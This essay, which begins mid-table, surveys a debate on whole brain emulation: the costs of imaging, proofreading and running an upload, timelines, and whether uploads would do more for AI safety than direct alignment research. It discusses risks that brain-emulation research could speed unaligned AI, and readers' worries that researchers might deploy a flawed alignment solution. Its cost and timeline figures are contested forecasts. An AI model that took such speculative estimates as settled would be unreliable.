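| Tavakoli's method with ExA-SPIM optics | 16,000 | $0.3–0.4 billion | A working combination of the two |
| Fine light-sheet with dissolving gel | 11,000 | $0.3 billion | Enough expansion, and a way to restain |
| davidad's synchrotron estimate | 3,600 | $3.6 billion | Protein labels, and a stain that shows synapses |

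The low-cost rows in the table all depend on something nobody has yet made work. Still, $120 billion now looks too high for a single pass. Six passes with the faster optics would take about 96,000 microscope-years, which would require roughly $2 billion of microscopes if the work were spread over ten years.

### Costs outside the microscope

If imaging gets that cheap, davidad's reason for ignoring other costs, such as storage, no longer holds. Collins and colleagues calculated that a scan of a human brain at one byte per 18-nanometre voxel would fill 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes). The hard disks to store it would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2023. Recording 24 proteins separately could multiply the data by 24, although they expect a real project to compress it as it arrives.

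Tracing the neurons could cost far more. People have to correct the mistakes software makes when it follows a fibre through millions of images. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. djbinder calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. At that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 trillion.

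Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, expects software to take over nearly all of this work. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, which would still leave a cost of roughly $1 trillion. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron has to fall from $1,000 to one cent, a factor of 100,000. Over four decades, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell by a factor of 165, from $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Barcoding each neuron, as Park and colleagues did in mice, would make tracing easier, but a person would presumably have to agree to the required virus injections before death.

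Slicing the brain is also an unsolved problem. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long, so researchers would have to slice it before or after expanding it. Collins and colleagues found little work on doing either reliably. Losing tissue at each cut could break the fibres that cross it.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

davidad ranked the steps by how soon AI would be able to speed them up. Turning images into a wiring diagram came first, since deep learning had begun to help with that in 2017. Next was modelling the nervous system's activity from the scan. Third was smarter microscopy, in which software decides where to point the beam so that the microscope gets more information from less light. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue came fourth. He put the planning of mass production last, along with repairs and spare parts, because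 that would take something close to a superintelligence that could keep a fleet of robots running without people.

PATHFINDER fits the top of this ranking. The second step looks harder than he suggested, because there is too little data for it. Kording and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, which they think succeeded mainly because biologists had already built a large standard dataset. Imaging is quickly getting cheaper, but the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years. They propose recording many individual synapses and pieces of neuron instead of whole circuits, and having the model generalise from those recordings. AI can help choose the experiments, but people or robots still have to do them.

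Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If laboratory work takes half of each cycle, making everything else instant only doubles the pace. The dialogue has a more hopeful version of this point. If researchers now ask what their model is missing a few times a week, automating the other steps might let them ask a few times a day.

### The first billion dollars

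Several projects that davidad would start with $1 billion would test the numbers above. Work on serial and parallel barcodes would show how many passes the tissue needs. A synchrotron beamline used only for brains would test the claimed ten- to hundredfold speed gains, and robotic assembly lines would show how cheaply microscopes can be made. Another suggestion in the dialogue was to grow from 6 microscopes to 60, then 600, then 6,000, moving to larger brains as each stage succeeded.

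Actual spending has been much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The largest related programme they describe is BRAIN CONNECTS, which has $150 million from the US National Institutes of Health. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole mouse brain by 2033. A thirtieth of a mouse brain is about 1/72,000 the size of a human brain. But Schons thinks new methods could reduce the cost of a complete mouse map to about $100 million and the time to five years.

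### When could an upload exist?

davidad's date of "before 2040" depended on unlimited funding, which has not arrived. Schons's optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. His budget is also hard to square with his own extrapolation of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, unless prices fall well below today's. And he expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be uploads of anyone in particular.

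In 2024, Collins and colleagues thought light microscopy might produce a human connectome in 25 to 50 years, or 2049 at the earliest, but they called this highly uncertain. djbinder agrees with Schons, but this adds little support because the memo relies mainly on the report Schons led.

All of these forecasts are for a project in which people do most of the work. djbinder also considers how long the project would take after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Neurons grown for experiments would still take one to three months to mature. The project would also have to learn how neurons behave and then check the method on at least one mouse before scanning a human. djbinder puts the total at six months if everything works the first time and the project spends about $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is realistic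 and several years quite possible.

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which would mean between 2031 and 2036. An upload before 2040 is therefore still possible, but most likely because AGI had arrived first and done much of the work.

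## Would uploads do more for AI safety than direct alignment research?

An upload that arrives after AGI would have to compete with it for the same work. It would need to do research at a useful speed and an affordable price, and people would need better reasons to trust it than to trust an AI. Emulation research could also do harm before it produced an upload, if AI companies found other uses for its results.

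### Could an upload that can't learn do research?

davidad had told jacobjacob that an upload might resemble the patient H.M., whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could talk and reason, but he forgot new facts and people within minutes. The comparison appears near the end of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, among the questions the participants did not get to. An upload with no synaptic plasticity at all might be worse off than H.M., who could still pick up new motor skills with practice.

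In the comments, Tsvi asked whether the claim was that thinking doesn't need lasting changes to the brain, or that some of it doesn't and that part is enough to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes doubted that the part without lasting changes was worth much. People asked to imagine an upside-down purple tree can immediately answer questions about it by recombining things they already know. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could do that about as well, and it already existed and was safe. Unlike GPT-4, people could work something out over hours or weeks, which Byrnes thought depends on permanently changing synapses. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it still couldn't write groundbreaking papers because it couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

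jacobjacob offered a test case. GPT-4 could not solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose someone uploads a gold medallist on the way into the exam and switches off plasticity. jacobjacob's hunch was that the upload would do about as well as the person. He recalled the medallist Neel Nanda describing something like introspecting very hard until answers suddenly appeared. Byrnes had no firm view on the exam, but he said that most of the figuring out had happened in the months of practice before it.

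In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's olympiad problems. If their connections stay fixed while they answer, as language models' usually do, jacobjacob was probably right that the exam doesn't require lasting changes to connections. The result also removes much of the reason to want such an upload, since AI can now do the task he had chosen to distinguish uploads from AI.

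davidad replied that an upload without learning might be enough if "Factored Cognition" is true. This is the hypothesis that hard problems can be split into short pieces, each of which somebody can solve without having followed the rest. A copy would read a brief, do an hour's work, write down the result and be restarted for the next brief. He was very unsure whether the hypothesis is true. He also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks uploads that can't learn would be useless for reducing the risk.

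The length of the pieces probably matters a lot. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one critic of emulation research argued that copies lasting 30 seconds could not tell good work from bad, so they would have to accept some very bad work or reject nearly everything. The critic guessed that five to ten hours might be enough, though this might take 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing as letting people do the work. The critic thought a month would probably be enough. In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder expects an emulation with frozen connections to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. If hard problems do split into short pieces, language models can work on those pieces too.

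### Would a hundred years be enough?

One commenter doubted that faster alignment researchers would lead to success, even if the uploads could learn, and expected the benefit to come from upgrading the uploads' intelligence. Another thought that ordinary researchers given a hundred years could probably solve alignment, if it can be solved at all, and could figure out how to upgrade themselves if necessary. Someone replied that after a hundred years the researchers would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone.

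Other readers asked whether that prediction also covered the most careful tenth of researchers, or a community of only Yudkowsky copies. One asked why anybody would have to build AGI when the hundred years were up. The disagreement seems to be about whether researchers can recognise a wrong answer. Extra time helps people who can check their work, but if the only real test of a solution is to build a superintelligence, a group could spend the century becoming more confident in a mistake.

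Small chemical changes alter people's personality and thinking, and upgrading an upload to be much smarter would be a far larger change. djbinder thinks the effects would be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design the researchers control.

The commenter jbash objected on more practical grounds that the world already has a strategy that would certainly work, not building strong AGI, and is not adopting it. Faster researchers might find nothing useful, or find something that everyone ignores.

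### What an upload costs to run

jbash also made the first rough estimate of running costs, which the dialogue had left out. It started from the machine needed to run GPT-4, which jbash put at four A100 chips costing $100,000, and multiplied by 1,000 for the number of synapses, 2 for their diversity, 5 for continuous learning, 2 for their complexity, 10 for moving data between chips and 1.5 for a simulated body and surroundings. That makes 300,000 such machines, or $30 billion for one upload. Another reader questioned the synapse count, and jbash admitted to being off by a factor of ten, which brings the cost down to about $3 billion.

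The 2026 memo gives a more careful estimate. A straightforward simulation updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives saves most of the arithmetic. The chips must still hold every synapse's state in memory, so memory now determines how many chips an upload needs. djbinder estimates 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which were introduced in 2022, or newer chips with the same total capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, the H100s would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

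The middle estimate of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour assumes that the simulation can discard many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works without them. If the simulation has to keep them, the estimate is 40,000 chips.

Speed is also limited, because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times real time, each step can take 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times real time, each step can take only ten microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. Adding chips would shorten the calculation but raise the price, and at a hundred times real time the whole step would last about as long as one message between chips. Even five times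 real time is far beyond anything achieved so far. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time.

The memo assumes that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The whole stock could run 2,000 uploads at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. One per cent of it could run 20 and 50, respectively.

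These figures make the hundred years of research look much less attractive. Fifty uploads running at five times real time would need 20 calendar years to complete it. At $40,000 an hour, each upload costs about $350 million a year, so all fifty would cost about $350 billion over the 20 years. The chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current AI model, or about 200 copies of a much larger future one.

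Prices will fall, and an upload might not need so much detail. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second could match the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times fewer than the memo's most efficient simulation uses. One reader argued in 2023 that dozens of neurons may be inefficiently performing a single mathematical operation that a computer can do directly. Replacing them with that operation would save a lot of computation. jbash answered that doing this safely requires understanding the brain very well, and that each simplification makes the result less like an upload and more like "a biology-inspired nonhuman AGI". A project that cuts costs this way loses part of its reason for trusting the upload.

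### Is a copied person easier to trust?

jacobjacob's suggestion of training a network to predict brain activity would give up even more. davidad thought such a network slightly better than one trained on words, because brain activity carries more information about the process that generates the words. But he shared Thiergart's worry about unfamiliar situations, and preferred to deduce behaviour from a scan. Thiergart expected a network of about the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 to be large enough, and saw the shortage of good recordings as the obstacle. If somebody overcame it, she feared, the result could be a powerful system that was not necessarily aligned.

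Thiergart and davidad wanted to try a milder use of brain data. At the time of the dialogue, they had a proposal open on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, to test whether data from human brains could make a language model better at predicting text and closer to human preferences. That would be direct alignment research, since it would improve an AI without copying anyone's brain.

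Sandberg was less worried about imitation. He said human minds usually go wrong in familiar human ways, so it matters a lot whether an emulation is truly human-like or only "humanish". He thought experiments could settle this by checking whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. He guessed that the simplest way for an emulation to imitate many human traits is to actually have them.

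An upload can be partly a copy and partly an imitation. davidad's plan also uses a learned rule for turning structure into activity, and researchers who don't understand some mechanism will be tempted to train a network to fill the gap. The 2026 critic described one possible result, an emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts as its artificial learning rules take over. davidad's argument for trusting uploads applies only to the parts that come from the scan.

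Errors in those learning rules might be hard to notice. djbinder points out that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment functioning seems robust. Learning and mood seem much more delicate, since antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect them. An upload with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly but change over weeks, like someone on a drug. djbinder fears that uploading could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

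A perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person copied, and it would be in a situation no human has ever faced. jbash expected few people to volunteer for a procedure that kills them, and suspected that some who did would be dangerous fanatics. Readers responded by pointing to astronauts, mountaineers and the terminally ill, and one imagined training "uploadonauts". Some people do seem likely to volunteer, but the project needs volunteers who are also excellent alignment researchers, and as jbash said, that leaves few to choose from.

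djbinder even thinks an AI may be the safer choice. Researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing it.

### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

jacobjacob and Thiergart had listed another worry that the dialogue never reached, that the technology for uploading might also help people build an unaligned AI modelled on the brain. They suspected that short timelines had made this moot. In 2026 the critic quoted above made a detailed case that it still matters. It concerns partial brain emulations, working models of some part or function of the brain that fall short of a whole person, along with the methods for making them:

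1. Brain emulation will advance piece by piece, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of the brain long before a whole person.
2. A project close to success must have understood some of what makes human brains powerful, including how they learn.
3. AI companies are good at turning such pieces into more capable systems, and do not need the other pieces that make a person humane.
4. Most projects will stop partway, and will then have sped up dangerous AI without producing an upload.

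On this view, emulation research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded. An emulated mouse, for example, would be harmless, but somebody else could copy its cortex, enlarge it many times over and train the result. The critic doubts that a project this large and long could be kept secret. Emulating only the brain's fast electrical activity would avoid revealing how the brain learns, but would produce the kind of upload that Byrnes thought no better than a language model.

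Byrnes tentatively agrees that projects aimed at a complete human emulation do more harm than good, but he makes an exception for connectomes. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a connectome would add little to the tens of thousands of papers on the cortex because it is a snapshot and does not show learning happening. He is interested in the hypothalamus and nearby regions, where a few thousand small groups of neurons produce innate drives, perhaps including compassion. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome would show which ones to study first, and might help people design an AI with kinder motives. The critic is not persuaded, and thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier.

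djbinder puts a number on the danger: $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, about 3%, by the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would pay for, about 7%. The product is 0.2% of a year. The first figure is low because most advances in deep learning since the 1980s owe little to the brain.

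This is reassuring about a modest grant, but it doesn't answer the critic. The critic accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and thinks the reason is how little neuroscientists have understood yet. The worry is about a project that nearly works, and the historical average is weak evidence about such a project. Supporters of the moonshot have the most reason to take the argument seriously, because they expect the research to go well.

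### What is $100 million worth?

djbinder also estimates how far the same $100 million would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Without a global moratorium on further AI development, the memo sees no role for uploads, because AI would be far ahead by the time they existed. With one, they might be ready before it collapsed. The money would help only by making them ready sooner.

Suppose a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and uploads take T months to build. If the money saves Δ months, the chance that this makes the difference is about

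h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is small when the moratorium is very stable, since uploads arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, since they arrive too late anyway. It is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder takes T to be 12 months and guesses that $100 million would save only 0.3 months, because AI would redo most of the earlier work after AGI. The maximum is then 0.9%, which the memo lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

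The remaining inputs are also guesses. djbinder gives a 10% chance that uploads are useful in principle, a 10% chance that the world then agrees to a moratorium, and a reduction in risk of 10 percentage points if uploads arrive before the moratorium ends. Multiplying all the inputs gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003, or three in a million. The memo expresses this as 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. By its estimate, the first $10 million would reduce risk five times as much per dollar and might be worth spending. Spending $1 billion, the sum jacobjacob had offered davidad, would reduce the risk by only about five in a million.

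The answer depends heavily on the guesses. Raising both of the 10% chances to 50% makes the result 25 times as high. The months saved matter just as much, and a long moratorium that let emulation mature without help from AGI would need a different calculation. Every version still needs a moratorium that lasts long enough, so an upload project could not replace an agreement to stop AI.

### Where direct alignment stands

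Direct alignment research has the advantage of studying systems that already exist, but it has not solved the problem. The 2026 critic argues that nobody in the field has worked out how to build an aligned AGI, and that some of the field's published ideas have sped up AI. Byrnes, who does this kind of research himself, also expects it to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are likely to fail too.

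Byrnes works on reward functions, which define what an AI learns to pursue. A company can build a powerful AI without choosing a good reward function, so he thinks that progress on finding one will come only if alignment researchers push for it, and that their work will hardly speed up AI. The critic agrees that the work is probably safe but doubts that it will succeed. The critic thinks that understanding an AI's values requires knowing whether they would survive as the AI examines and changes itself, and that to know this, one has to study how intelligence works.

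djbinder's case for trusting AI over uploads depends on such disputes ending well. Seeing inside a language model helps only if researchers can tell from what they see whether it is safe. But an upload would need checking too, and nobody has yet shown how to confirm that an emulation has kept a person's character.

AI might also supply the extra research time that jacobjacob hoped to get from uploads, and far more cheaply. Whether that would help depends partly on whether people can check the AI's work. They would face the same difficulty with a century of research by uploads.

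Direct research is the better bet for the next few years, mostly because of timing. djbinder expects uploads to arrive a year or more after AGI, which would probably be too late to help align the first dangerous systems. Uploads would be the better bet only if governments stopped AI development for long enough to build them and the builders could show that the copies were faithful.

davidad had reached a negative view of uploading by the time of the dialogue. In the comments he said that even if uploads could think well enough without learning, and even if researchers could simulate every mechanism of plasticity, "I still don't think this saves the world". This was part of the reason he was no longer pursuing it.

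Davidad has since become much more optimistic about AI. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. He regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as "one hundred percent inevitable", but not necessarily bad. He is a moral realist, so he thinks some things are good whatever anyone believes. He also thinks cultural evolution has given humans values that lead towards those things when people reflect on them. If he is right, an AI might reach good values by reflection without being a copy of a person, and safety would be a weaker reason to make uploads. He would still like to be among the first people uploaded.
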